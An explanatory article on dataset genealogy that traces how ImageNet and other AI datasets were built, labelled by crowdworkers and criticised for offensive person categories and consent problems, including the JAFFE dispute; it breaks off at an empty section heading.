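# Dataset genealogy: where AI benchmarks and training corpora come from and what values they carry

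## What dataset genealogy is and how it is done

Dataset genealogy is the critical history of the datasets used to train and test artificial intelligence. Its practitioners ask who chose a dataset's categories, where its material came from, who labelled it, what its makers threw away, and how it became a standard. The name comes from a research programme proposed in 2020 by a group of researchers, most of them at Google.

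A training corpus is a collection of text, images or both from which a model learns. A training procedure adjusts the model until it captures patterns in the examples, so gaps in the examples tend to become gaps in the model. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cat detector that will have a hard time with a cat in a yard if every cat in its training photographs is indoors. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. If the test photographs contain no outdoor cats either, the detector can get a high score and still fail in the yard. ImageNet, which grew after 2009 to some 14 million web photographs under more than 20,000 category names, has served as both a training corpus and a benchmark.

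*Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) gives a more exact account, drawn from David Schlangen's work on language processing. A task consists of possible inputs, possible outputs and an expected mapping from one to the other. People can define that mapping in words ("given a recording, write down what the speaker said") or by listing pairs of inputs and outputs, and a dataset is such a list. A benchmark is sound only if the list fairly represents the task described in words. For a practical task, the items must resemble what the system will meet in use. For a task meant to reveal a general ability, somebody has to show that success depends on that ability. Much of dataset genealogy examines how the list differs from the description.

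### How people make a dataset

A small team building a cat detector for an animal shelter's website might begin by choosing the task and its categories. They have to decide what counts as a cat, including whether to count a cartoon cat or a tail sticking out from under a sofa. If the shelter also wants photographs sorted into "friendly" and "unfriendly", the team is assuming that a picture can show an animal's temperament, and a nervous cat labeled "unfriendly" may wait longer for a home.

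Real categories carry assumptions of the same kind. JAFFE, a 1998 dataset, contains photographs of ten Japanese women acting out facial expressions in a laboratory, each labelled with one of six emotions or "neutral". In *Excavating AI* (2019), the scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen point out that the labels rest on the assumptions that emotions are visual concepts, that six of them plus a neutral state are enough, and that a face reliably reveals a feeling.

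The team then collects the cat pictures. The cheapest source is a web image search, which returns what people like to photograph and post, ranked by a search company's software. No one asks the photographers for permission. The team could instead visit shelters and ask permission, but it would get far fewer pictures, so it has to weigh the size and cost of the dataset against consent. Paullada and colleagues quote a data scientist who summarized common practice as "if it is available to us, we ingest it."

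To label the data, the team hires annotators, often crowdworkers who do small online jobs at a fixed price per item. The team writes their instructions, sets their pay and decides how to resolve disagreements, such as whether to label an image a cat when only three out of five annotators see one. When Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet in 2019 by following the original documented procedure, its statistical properties differed from the original's. Paullada and colleagues trace most of the difference to how multiple annotators' answers were combined into a single label, because different thresholds for agreement produced very different datasets.

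The team then removes blurred pictures, duplicates, and pictures on which the annotators disagreed. The last step cleans the data, but it also discards the black cat in a dark hallway and keeps the tabby facing the camera, so the finished set is easier than the shelter's real photographs. People who build text corpora from the web often skip labelling, so their filters determine most of what the corpus contains. A filter might be a list of banned words or a program that keeps pages resembling what someone considers good writing.

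When the team releases the dataset, it decides how much to disclose about the instructions, the pay and the rejected images, and whether to tell photographers how to get a picture removed. Published records tend to give little detail on these points. Geiger and colleagues examined more than a hundred papers that analysed Twitter data and found no consistent practice for documenting how researchers had collected and annotated it.

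Adoption is the step the team controls least. Other researchers download the cat pictures, report scores on them, and perhaps use them to judge a wildlife camera or a veterinary tool. Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and two colleagues counted dataset use across five years of submissions to the website Papers With Code. Communications of the ACM reported their finding that eight datasets each appeared more than 500 times, while most appeared in fewer than ten papers. The choices of a few small teams therefore affect a very large share of the field's work.

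### Infrastructure and naturalization

*Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) sets out the research programme. It describes datasets as infrastructure in the sociological sense, meaning tools and arrangements that other work depends on and that users stop noticing as long as they function. Training datasets shape which categories a model can recognise, and benchmarks shape what a subfield counts as progress, because researchers come to equate a higher score with an advance.

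Popular datasets are also like fruit flies in genetics. Researchers use them in place of messier things because they are cheap, available and easy to handle. Zeynep Tufekci had earlier made the same complaint about social media research, in which Twitter's niche user base played an outsized role because Twitter was convenient to study. Finally, researchers carry their habits between universities and companies, and they tend to see a company's data as much larger but rarely as different in kind.

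Naturalization is the process by which people come to take a dataset for granted as neutral and forget the choices behind it. Denton and colleagues borrow the concept from infrastructure studies. It happens faster when machine learning textbooks cover data briefly or not at all, papers give too little detail about how their authors collected and annotated it, and software packages let researchers load a famous dataset without reading about it. Whether people notice those choices also depends on their relationship to the dataset. An annotator who sorted its pictures, or a woman who finds her holiday photograph among them, can easily see that people made it.

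Around 2020, the usual response to a system that failed for some group of people was to collect more data about that group. Denton and colleagues accept that balancing a dataset helps on certain technical measures of fairness, but object that it leaves the dataset's categories and purposes unchanged and can mean gathering still more material from people who are already under heavy surveillance. In *Lines of Sight*, Hanna and colleagues add that if fairness depends on the quantity of data, only firms with enormous stores of it can provide fairness. They propose instead to "study up", an anthropologists' phrase for using the tools of social science to study people with power, in this case the people who design datasets.

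### The four questions

The 2020 programme has four research questions, each with its own way of working.

1. How do dataset makers describe and justify their decisions? Here the researcher reads the dataset and its documentation as a text, partly with a fixed coding scheme and partly by letting themes emerge. One thing to look for is whether the makers treat data as an object of research in its own right or as a by-product of building models.
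2. What were the conditions of a dataset's creation? This calls for long study of a handful of influential datasets, including interviews with their creators and with others who worked on them. Denton and colleagues compare the problem to that of HeLa cells, a line of research cells that began with tissue taken from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cervical cancer, without her consent.
3. How does a dataset become authoritative, and what does its authority do to research? Good results alone do not guarantee adoption; scientists also have to win over sceptics and recruit allies. The evidence lies in citation patterns and in the networks that link institutions. Authority has costs too. The deep learning methods that ImageNet helped to establish need computing power that only large technology companies and major universities can afford.
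4. What are the working practices now? Negotiations over a category or a deadline seldom leave an archival record, so the programme proposes ethnography, which means spending time in laboratories in places such as Silicon Valley, Toronto and Montreal and watching people work.

The 2020 paper proposes a plan and reports no findings of its own. The same researchers carried out part of the plan a year later by reading the texts and talks about ImageNet.

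### What the programme takes from Foucault

The term "genealogy" comes from the French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault, who took it from Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morals*. A genealogist picks something that looks natural or inevitable and traces the practices, institutions and conflicts that shaped it. The resulting history includes dead ends and accidents instead of showing steady progress. Denton, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues argue in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021) that this method suits AI particularly well because the field habitually describes itself as continuously improving.

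Two other ideas carry over. The first is that intentions explain only part of what happened. A dataset maker may want careful labels but get rushed ones because grants are short, conferences have deadlines and crowdwork platforms sell judgements by the piece. The second is Foucault's view that power not only forbids things but also creates roles and determines what people in those roles can do. For example, an annotator on a crowdwork platform can answer "cat" or "no cat" but has no button for reporting a bad question.

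They read Foucault's genealogy as amoral, whereas theirs is meant to improve how people make datasets. They do not set out to show that ImageNet is illegitimate. A category's origin in a 1980s dictionary shows that somebody could have chosen a different category and that the choice needs a defence, but it does not prove that the category is wrong.

### Archaeology, audits and lineage

Crawford and Paglen call their project an "archeology of datasets". Over two years they looked at hundreds of image collections, going back to the first face recognition experiments of the early 1960s, and examined each one at the level of its overall taxonomy, its individual classes, and its single labelled pictures. This works even when the makers have left no papers and will not talk, because the evidence is the dataset itself. The method is good at exposing a dataset's assumptions but weaker at explaining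 how they got there and who might have objected.

In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, Denton and colleagues criticise this kind of archaeology more sharply. They write that it seems to promise that once the hidden assumptions are exposed, someone can remove the bias and carry on. They want to know what made those assumptions workable, including the funding and the labour platforms. The two approaches differ less in practice than in theory, since Crawford and Paglen also trace ImageNet's categories to their source and its pictures to search engines.

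A content audit measures what is in a dataset. Buolamwini and Gebru showed, for example, that prominent face datasets contained far too few darker-skinned people, which they could not have established by reading papers. An audit produces frequencies that others can check. It does not show why the makers collected what they did, and its findings are limited to what the auditor thought to look for and the categories the auditor chose.

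Lineage tracing identifies the earlier datasets and versions from which a dataset descends, and it can also identify later users. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, counted five official versions of ImageNet and at least four unofficial ones, then checked which of them 65 published models had used. Twenty-four used the 2011 release, which the official website no longer offers. Only one used the revised 2021 release, although 20 of the models were newer than that release. Tracing can therefore show where a defect may have spread and whether anyone used a corrected version, but not whether the defect mattered or why people tolerated it.

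Genealogy has the opposite profile. It can explain a choice and recover the alternatives, but it cannot say how many pictures in a million the choice affected. Most good studies therefore combine methods:

- Reading papers, slides and recorded talks is the cheapest method and shows how makers justified themselves in public. The 2021 ImageNet study used fifteen such sources.
- Interviews and ethnography reach decisions that nobody wrote down. They depend on access, and interviews about old projects depend on memory as well.
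- Content audits may proceed by hand, by keyword search or with a classifier. Hand viewing finds things no one thought to search for, but it is slow: the artist Everest Pipkin spent hundreds of hours watching the whole of a video dataset from MIT.
- Retrospective documentation means that an outsider writes, years later, the record that the makers never did, usually as a datasheet (a structured account of a dataset's purpose, contents and making).
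- Tracking use and copies relies on citation counts, model repositories and download sites to establish who still depends on a dataset, including one that its makers have withdrawn.

### Source criticism

Historians have long practised source criticism, which means establishing a document's provenance, authenticity and completeness before drawing conclusions from it. Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI*, argue that people who curate data for AI should do the same, because AI researchers have particularly neglected provenance, or who created a dataset, with what intention and in what setting. They say many datasets come with so little information about why they were created that critics have almost nothing to examine. The paper is also a chapter of Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*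 (2026).

*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) sets out the routine for historians who use machine learning to code their sources. It advises them to place the source in its time and region and to consider the author's role and intentions. They should also document the layers of its compilation, check for gaps and for changes in the process from one part to another, and compare it with other sources of similar content. They should do all this before starting on the "gold standard" labels that will be used to judge a model.

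The steps of source criticism fit an AI dataset with little adjustment. For the shelter's cat pictures, the layers are the search engine, the download script, the annotators and the filter, and a gap might be every cat whose owner does not post photographs. Recht and colleagues in effect compared similar sources when they rebuilt ImageNet's test set. Source criticism lacks genealogy's interest in authority. A source critic can decide how far to trust a dataset for a given purpose without asking why others already trust it.

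Alvarez and colleagues warn that researchers often blame a bad dataset on "annotator bias" when the annotators had to fit complicated judgements into rigid categories, under instructions somebody else wrote, for low pay and with little chance to ask questions. They also caution against treating data as the only source of harm, since later decisions about the model and its use can do as much damage.

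Other researchers have begun to apply the historian's approach to benchmarks. *Benchmarking as Source Criticism* (2026) compares five tests of how well language models handle history. Some leading benchmarks in this field suggest expert-level performance, while other evaluations find dramatic failures of historical reasoning. Because the results differ so much, interpreting them requires looking at how each test was made. Northeastern University's *Data Ark* describes the AI Provenance Index, a project at the university in which art historians, museum scholars and AI researchers are developing ways to document, cite and interpret training datasets.

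### Can a reading be wrong?

The main doubt about genealogy is that its interpretations are hard to test. Suppose a dataset paper never mentions what the annotators earned. One reader might take the omission as evidence that the makers saw the workers as interchangeable, while another might attribute it to a page limit and the habits of the time. Neither reader could settle the question from the paper alone. The choice of texts raises the same doubt, because a different selection might support a different story.

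In *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, Denton, Hanna and Amironesei defend the method by its purpose, an ethics of knowledge "with measurable outcomes", which should lead to technical standards that are themselves "open to contestation". They also list their sources and note that none are by the people who labelled ImageNet, mostly because few such texts survive. This is a fair reply to the charge that nothing practical follows from a genealogy, but it only partly answers the charge that a reading cannot be refuted, because a useful standard can come out of a mistaken history.

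Some claims about how a dataset was made can be tested by experiment. Computer vision researchers had long suspected that ImageNet's pictures were stereotyped and too simple. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) compared ImageNet with LAIONet, a counterpart built by searching only the captions of images in the web collection LAION. Models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on LAIONet. Shirali and Hardt attribute this to how the images were selected. They argue that people who pick images by looking at them favor typical-looking ones, and that a caption contains too little information about the picture for this preference to have the same effect. Their experiments could have contradicted this explanation but supported it.

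The claim that crowdwork made annotators interchangeable needs a different kind of evidence: the instructions annotators received, the pay rates they earned, and their own accounts of the work. ImageNet's makers did not publish the pay rates.

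## ImageNet's founding papers and talks

ImageNet's makers left an unusually full record of how they worked, except on pay. Fei-Fei Li, then a junior computer scientist at Princeton, began planning the dataset in 2006. Vision researchers at the time tested their programs on small collections of images. PASCAL VOC, a leading benchmark, had 20 categories. Li wanted to "map out the entire world of objects". The full 2011 release holds 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, and 49,000 workers in 167 countries helped sort them.

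### From dictionary to dataset

ImageNet's categories came from WordNet, an English word database that the psychologist George A. Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning into synsets (synonym sets) and arranges the synsets in a hierarchy. For example, husky falls under working dog, which falls under dog, carnivore and mammal. According to *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, the linguist Christiane Fellbaum told Li about an abandoned side project to find one illustrative picture for every WordNet concept. Li decided to use search engines to find hundreds of pictures for each.

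*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009), the founding paper, describes a plan to fill most of WordNet's 80,000 noun synsets with 500 to 1,000 pictures each, about 50 million in all. At the time, the dataset had 3.2 million pictures in 12 branches, such as mammal, vehicle and fruit. The full dataset also had categories for people, and many of those categories were offensive.

1. For each synset, they sent the synonyms to several image search engines. An engine returned a thousand pictures at most, so they multiplied the queries. They added words from parent categories ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the terms into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After they removed duplicates, a synset had more than 10,000 candidates on average.
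2. They put the candidates on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork website. A worker saw a set of pictures with the synset's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and picked out the pictures that contained the thing. The instructions encouraged workers to accept an object even if something partly hid it or the scene was cluttered.
3. They combined several workers' votes on each picture and kept the pictures with enough support.

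The second step was necessary because most search results were wrong. Deng and colleagues put the average accuracy of image search at around 10%. *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, a set of slides by Li (2010), gives a higher figure of 26% for mammals, ranging from 80% for the bottlenose dolphin to 1% for the fanaloka, a small mammal from Madagascar.

The third step was more elaborate than the majority rule people often describe. For each synset, at least ten workers first voted on a sample of pictures. From those votes the team estimated how likely a picture was to be correct for each combination of yes and no votes. Two yeses and no noes meant 97% confidence for "cat" but only 83% for "Burmese cat". The team then collected votes on each remaining picture until the picture passed a set confidence level, so harder categories needed more votes. A separate group of people checked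 a sample of 80 synsets and judged 99.7% of the pictures correct.

Li's team had tried or considered two other ways to do the checking, the first of which was to use Princeton undergraduates. The 2010 slides give the calculation that ended that plan: checking 10,000 candidate pictures for each of 40,000 categories three times, at two pictures a second, would take 600 million seconds, or about 19 years. That is how long one person would need without ever sleeping, though later accounts give it as the time the students would have needed. The assumed speed was also optimistic, since the average Mechanical Turk worker managed about 50 pictures a minute. A few hundred students could in principle have finished within a year or so, but the team could not afford them.

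The other idea was to have an algorithm sort the pictures first so that people had less to do. The team gave it up because the labels could then be no better than the algorithms of the day, and they wanted a "gold standard" set by people. They found Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2008. They had 3 million images by December and 11 million by April 2010.

### The 2012 contest

From 2010 to 2017 the team ran a yearly contest on part of the dataset. ImageNet's slides on the first contest list 1,000 categories, 1.2 million training images and 150,000 new test images. Under the best-known measure, a program made five guesses about each test image and scored an error if none matched the label. The early winners used hand-designed visual features and got at least a quarter of the images wrong.

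In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto entered a neural network with 60 million adjustable parameters in the ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3%, more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. Neural networks were an old idea and had already done well in speech recognition, but this result turned the field towards what people now call deep learning.

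It also raised ImageNet's standing, because a network with that many parameters needed something like a million labelled pictures. In *The agency of computer vision models as optical instruments*, Smits and Wevers (2022) count 19,745 citations of ImageNet by December 2020. ImageNet is also one of the eight datasets that dominated the Papers With Code submissions.

None of this tested whether the labels were correct. A contest score measures agreement with the labels, so a network that had learned the annotators' shared mistakes would have scored higher.

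### Fifteen texts

*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*, by Denton, Hanna, Amironesei and colleagues, examines what the people around ImageNet took for granted. It uses critical discourse analysis, which studies how wording and omissions reflect relations of power. Ten of the 15 texts it analyzes come from ImageNet's makers or report on them: five papers, three recorded talks, a slide deck and a news article. Other researchers wrote the remaining five, including papers on datasets that followed ImageNet's example.

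Few texts by labellers survive, and the critics preferred texts with institutional weight, which in practice meant texts by researchers. The study can therefore show how the makers talked about the labellers, but not what the work was like. Ten of the 15 texts date from 2015 or later, when the makers were looking back on a success, so they are better evidence of how the field later told ImageNet's story than of what anyone thought in 2008.

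### More data as a good in itself

The first of the study's three themes is that researchers came to want more data as a matter of course. Vision researchers took up the phrase "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" from the title of an article on web text by three Google researchers. Li co-authored a 2016 paper on the unreasonable effectiveness of *noisy* data, which found that web pictures could train a good classifier even without careful labelling. In 2017 researchers at Google and Carnegie Mellon got record results from JFT-300, an internal Google collection of 300 million images.

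Having its own ImageNet became a sign that a field had matured. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) has a slide of "the ImageNet of x" that includes SpaceNet, ShapeNet, MusicNet, EventNet and a Medical ImageNet. A 2018 blog post announced that "NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived", meaning that language processing had caught up.

This is good evidence of a fashion, but weaker evidence for the stronger claim in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* that the makers' discourse treats the accumulation of data "as an end in itself". The 2016 and 2017 papers measured how well models did with the extra pictures, and the researchers wanted more data because it improved the results.

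The founding team also had a testable argument for scale. Li reported in 2010 that when the team compared two families of recognition methods on more and more categories, their ranking reversed. If that is right, a benchmark with 20 categories can favor a method that does worse on a larger set. The team also cared about accuracy. A rival collection already had 80 million thumbnail images, but perhaps only 10 to 25% of them were clean. Deng and colleagues built a smaller collection and paid people to check it. They then ran the same recognition method on the checked images and on an imitation of the rival collection made from their own unchecked candidates, and the checked images gave better results.

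The critics' most telling example comes from outside the 15 texts. In 2020 an image model turned pictures of Barack Obama and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez into white faces. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, blamed the training data. Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, pointed to broader criticisms of what people use such technology for. Someone who thinks every failure comes from a shortage of examples would hardly see Gebru's objection as being about the model.

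### Meaning as something self-evident in the picture

The second theme is that ImageNet's makers, as Denton and colleagues argue, treated what a picture shows as a fact that anyone can see. These critics think that how people interpret a picture depends on their experience and on the setting in which they look at it.

ImageNet's founding paper describes search results as 10% accurate and reports that workers were asked to "verify" them. The words "accurate" and "verify" both assume that a right answer exists. The documentation also barely explains why a dictionary noun should correspond to a set of photographs.

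The other evidence is a 2012 talk in which Li said that the brain has whole regions devoted to recognising objects and that young children can recognise tens of thousands of categories without explicit teaching. She also described an experiment in which people could describe a photograph after seeing it for a fraction of a second. She showed one undergraduate's description and said, to laughter, that the student was "not special".

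The joke is weak evidence. Li was making the ordinary scientific point that the result did not depend on a gifted subject, and "accuracy" is a common term in search-engine research. The team also knew that people disagree about pictures. Deng and colleagues print six workers' answers on whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. The workers agreed on one picture, split four to two on another and split three to three on the last.

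Deng and colleagues also concluded that some synsets are hard to illustrate, and gave "two-year-old horse" as an example. Li's slides show that workers could report such a category as "unimagable". The team added a quiz on the definitions because some workers were not reading them and WordNet's meanings can be surprising, such as "keyboard" in the sense of a holder with hooks for keys. The quiz suggests that the team did not believe naming comes naturally at a glance.

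The critics have a stronger case against the labeling procedure. Deng and colleagues write that workers make mistakes or ignore instructions, and that they disagree about subtle categories. Their remedy for both problems is to collect more votes. That works if a right answer exists and workers make different mistakes, but not if most of them share a misconception. Ecologists who later checked the wild-animal pictures in the contest's validation set found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and more than 90% in some classes.

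Voting also cannot correct a skewed set of candidate images. ImageNet's trout photos tend to show fishing trophies and its lobster photos tend to show food, because those are the photographs people posted in the 2000s. A worker who accepts a picture of a man holding up a trout has made no mistake, but a model trained on thousands of such pictures learns to associate trout with anglers, and the labels don't show this skew.

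### The workers

The third theme is that the makers' accounts hide the labour. Li and Deng's 2017 slides introduce Mechanical Turk under the heading "A Godsend Emerges", and Li used the word "godsend" again in a 2019 talk. Denton and colleagues add that the makers called the workers "heroes", but they cite no text for that word, so the case should not rely on it. Their main evidence is that none of the makers' publications gives the workers' pay, their demographic characteristics or the countries where most of them lived.

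The oddest slide, from 2010, is headed "So are we exploiting chained prisoners?" and has a cartoon of a tired convict with a ball and chain. In response, the next slides present survey figures from Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University. Most Mechanical Turk workers in his survey did the work on top of a full-time job, and most earned less than $100 a week from it. One chart marks a typical Stanford graduate student's income for comparison. Another slide has the ImageNet logo over a graph of American investor optimism recovering from the financial crisis. It includes the claim that the project "hired more than 25,000 AMT workers in this period of time!!"

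Denton and colleagues take the investor graph as a joke, and it surely is. The convict slide is also a joke, but it shows that somebody on the team had thought of the ethical question. The answer does not settle that question, because Ipeirotis surveyed Mechanical Turk workers in general, and a worker's having another job does not show whether ImageNet's tasks paid decently by the hour.

ImageNet's makers mentioned the workers often and proudly as a group, so "invisible" is too strong, but they did not credit them as individuals. The opening slide of the same deck, which calls ImageNet "team work", names professors, graduate students and two "WordNet friends", and credits a company, Dolores Lab, as "AMT partner". It does not credit the people who did the sorting. The makers could hardly have listed 49,000 names, and Mechanical Turk identifies workers to its customers by code, but they could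 have published a pay rate and a table of the workers' countries.

The founding paper also supports the claim that crowdwork made annotators interchangeable. Deng and colleagues calculated their confidence in a picture only from the number of yes and no votes, so the vote of someone who bred Burmese cats had the same weight as that of someone who had just looked up the breed. The critics infer interchangeability from the way Li talked about vision, but the voting table is better evidence for it.

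### Is ImageNet typical?

Findings from a close reading of one dataset may reflect only one team's habits, but Smits and Wevers compared the papers behind six benchmarks that shaped computer vision between 2004 and 2020.

| Dataset | Categories | Images | Citations by December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 101 | 101 | 9,247 | 3,825 |
| Caltech 256 | 256 | 30,607 | 2,161 |
| PASCAL VOC | 20 | 11,000 | 9,626 |
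| ImageNet | 21,841 | 14,197,122 | 19,745 |
| MS COCO | 91 | 328,000 | 12,701 |
| Open Images | 19,794 | 9,178,275 | 376 |

Smits and Wevers followed each team through the choice of task and categories, collection, labelling and evaluation. Whatever reasons the makers gave, their categories depended on which applications seemed useful, which pictures they could download and which things words could describe without ambiguity. Four of the six collections drew on the photo-sharing site Flickr, so what they show of the world is tied to the years when people used the site. ImageNet also used other search engines. Smits and Wevers found that all the teams were silent about subjective choices and crowd labour, so ImageNet is not unusual in this respect.

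A larger survey came from Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton in *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021). They collected about 500 computer vision datasets and sampled 114 of the publications that introduced them, across different vision tasks. They analysed these in two ways, with a structured coding scheme and with a looser search for themes, and described four preferences:

- efficiency over care
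- universality over context
- impartiality over positionality, meaning attention to how people's backgrounds affect what they see
- work on models over work on data

ImageNet fits the first three well. It relied on piecework, aimed to cover the entire world of objects, and counted votes without regard to who cast them. It does not fit the fourth, because Li called the construction of large image datasets "a new research area" in her 2010 slides, and the team spent years acting on that view when few colleagues shared it. Hanna and Denton also worked on the ImageNet study, so the two results are not fully independent. A team with other commitments might have sorted the same 114 publications under different headings.

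*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) examines the people who use datasets more than those who make them. It covers the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion and marked every sentence that presented a property of the research as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, worked through ten papers together until they agreed completely, and added new values as they found them. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

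Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. None of the papers mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Sixty-eight of the 100 did not mention any societal need, and four argued rigorously for a connection to one. Two mentioned that the work might cause harm, and only one of those discussed the harm.

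The share of papers with an author at a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% ten years later. The share with an author at one of the largest technology companies rose from 13% to 47%.

Of the papers that valued efficiency, only 15% valued needing few resources, and the usual benefit was being able to train something bigger. Performance meant average correctness on an existing dataset, with every item counting equally. None of the papers considered whether the people in a dataset's pictures had agreed to be there, which is an example of naturalization among the people who use datasets.

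The counts are reliable enough to show a gap as large as the one between 96% for performance and zero for justice, but small differences between values mean little. Two people annotated 40% of the papers and agreed on 87% of the decisions about values, but agreement was easy because most values are absent from most sentences. On a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.45, which counts as moderate. Agreement was better on societal need and on harm.

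The sample is a bigger limitation. Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous papers because those shape the field, so the percentages do not describe machine learning as a whole. Conference papers are also short, and their authors may care about things they had no room to discuss or that reviewers would not have rewarded. All 100 papers predate 2020, when NeurIPS began asking authors for a statement on the broader impact of their work, so the figure for harm in particular reflects practice before that change.

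*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to far more of computer science by using software to identify the values in abstracts. The planned next step is to check whether particular values are associated with citations and funding, which would show how unusual the famous papers are. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labelling with keyword searches and simple classifiers, but rejected it because it favoured values that are easy to spot.

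### What the makers could afford

Some of what the critics object to happened because Li had very little funding. According to a 2017 news article that Denton and colleagues cite, senior Princeton faculty told her the project was too ambitious for a junior professor. Her applications for federal grants failed, and commenters wrote that the proposal's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman.

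Workers went through about 160 million candidate pictures. If each picture needed three votes and a worker could judge 50 a minute, the job took about 160,000 hours, which would have cost nearly $1.2 million at the 2009 US minimum wage. This explains why the team turned to piecework, but not why it didn't disclose the rates.

The team then made ImageNet free for researchers. Birhane and colleagues argue that taking very large datasets for granted favours institutions with the resources to collect and process them, and that is true of a company's private data. ImageNet partly reduced that advantage, because the university group that won in 2012 did not have to collect a million pictures first.

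The makers were also open about their methods. Denton and colleagues "applaud" them for this and add that many others in the subfield are not open about theirs. ImageNet's website offers downloads of the project's papers, along with slides and data for some of them. The convict cartoon is in a slide deck that the team posted there. By contrast, the critics could report nothing about the origin of JFT-300, a collection some twenty times the size of ImageNet, except that its images are "vaguely said to be sourced from Google Image Search".

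## ImageNet's categories for people

ImageNet's makers took their nouns from WordNet, and about one in eight of those nouns named a kind of person. A dictionary needs insults because people use them and a reader may want to know what they mean, but labeling a photograph "loser" makes a claim about the person in it.

The team knew that WordNet contained slurs, and in 2009 it dropped every synset whose gloss (short definition) included the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". In *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019), Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Li and Deng, concede that this filter was imperfect. It could catch only the insults that WordNet's editors had marked as such. It left 2,832 categories of people, with nearly 1.2 million pictures.

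Yang and colleagues give several reasons why a photograph of a stranger could pass the annotators' vote for a word like "snob". There were so many candidate pictures that a few were likely to collect enough votes even for a word no picture can show. People lean towards "yes" when asked whether a picture contains something. Search engines also return the most distinctive pictures they have. For example, annotators could easily agree on the pictures for "Bahamian", which mostly show people in traditional costume that Bahamians wear only on special occasions.

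### What Crawford and Paglen found

The person categories got little attention for ten years. Most researchers used the 1,000 contest categories, of which only scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player are people. Crawford and Paglen examined the other person categories for *Excavating AI*. They found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person" and a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat, with one arm across her pregnant stomach, labelled "snob". The categories also included racist slurs, and separate entries for assistant and associate professors, although a person's face doesn't show their academic rank.

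ImageNet inherited WordNet's hierarchy along with its words. "Hermaphrodite" was a subcategory of "bisexual", which was a subcategory of "sensualist". Crawford and Paglen compare this to how the Library of Congress classed books on gay life under "Abnormal Sexual Relations, Including Sexual Crimes" until a campaign by librarians got the heading changed in 1972.

To show what such labels could do, they trained a model on only the person categories and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, a face detector found the faces and the model gave each one an ImageNet label. Many of the results were insulting, as the two had intended. Because the model could choose only from person categories, the results showed what was in the labels but were not evidence of how ordinary products trained on ImageNet treated people.

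In September 2019 The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that ImageNet's own team had classed 438 person categories as offensive in any context and another 1,155 as offensive in some contexts, together more than half of all person categories. Crawford and Paglen said that Roulette had "achieved its aims" and took it down. Roulette does not appear to have prompted the repair, though. In a September 2019 post on ImageNet's website, Yang and colleagues wrote that they had begun their project in September 2018, and they had disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019.

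Crawford and Paglen had noticed the pictures disappear in January and had mixed feelings about it. People had already downloaded the dataset many times, so removing the pictures would not stop its use, but it would make it harder for outsiders to examine what existing systems had learned from.

### The faces in the gallery

The essay accompanied *Training Humans*, an exhibition at the Fondazione Prada in Milan that had its own consent problem. More than a hundred of the faces shown came from JAFFE, a set of Japanese women's facial expressions. Michael Lyons, who made JAFFE with two colleagues, objected in *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020). The women had agreed to non-commercial scientific use, but visitors bought tickets, the museum shop sold a catalogue containing the pictures, and a second show was part of a Prada event in Paris. The foundation's claim that all this was non-commercial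 scientific research is hard to accept.

Crawford had told an interviewer that people who found their face in the exhibition could have it removed. Lyons answers that consent has to come beforehand. By the time he noticed, visitors' photographs of the show had spread across social media, and Getty Images was selling one that clearly showed a volunteer's face. He got that photograph taken down, and writes that the volunteer was "shocked and dismayed" when he told her.

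In *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021), Lyons also disputes Crawford and Paglen's claims that JAFFE's purpose was to help machines label emotions and that it assumed a fixed link between a face and a feeling. He says the team took the pictures in 1996 to compare a mathematical model of vision with human perception. Sixty Japanese women rated the pictures on a five-point scale for each of six emotion words, and a file that comes with the dataset warns that expressions are always mixtures. The ratings support his account, since only a quarter of the "fear" poses were rated highest for fear. Crawford and Paglen's correction (2021) to the journal version of the essay records that the editor removed the JAFFE picture over copyright and consent, and also removed the sentence about JAFFE's purpose.

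Lyons is right about what the makers intended, and anyone could have learned it by reading the file. The essay's description fits JAFFE's later users better. Lyons himself says that researchers came to use the set as a benchmark for classifying expressions, and he doubts that many of the engineers among them had thought much about the psychology of emotion. The findings about ImageNet do not depend on JAFFE, and ImageNet's own team confirmed the most serious of them.

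### How the repair worked

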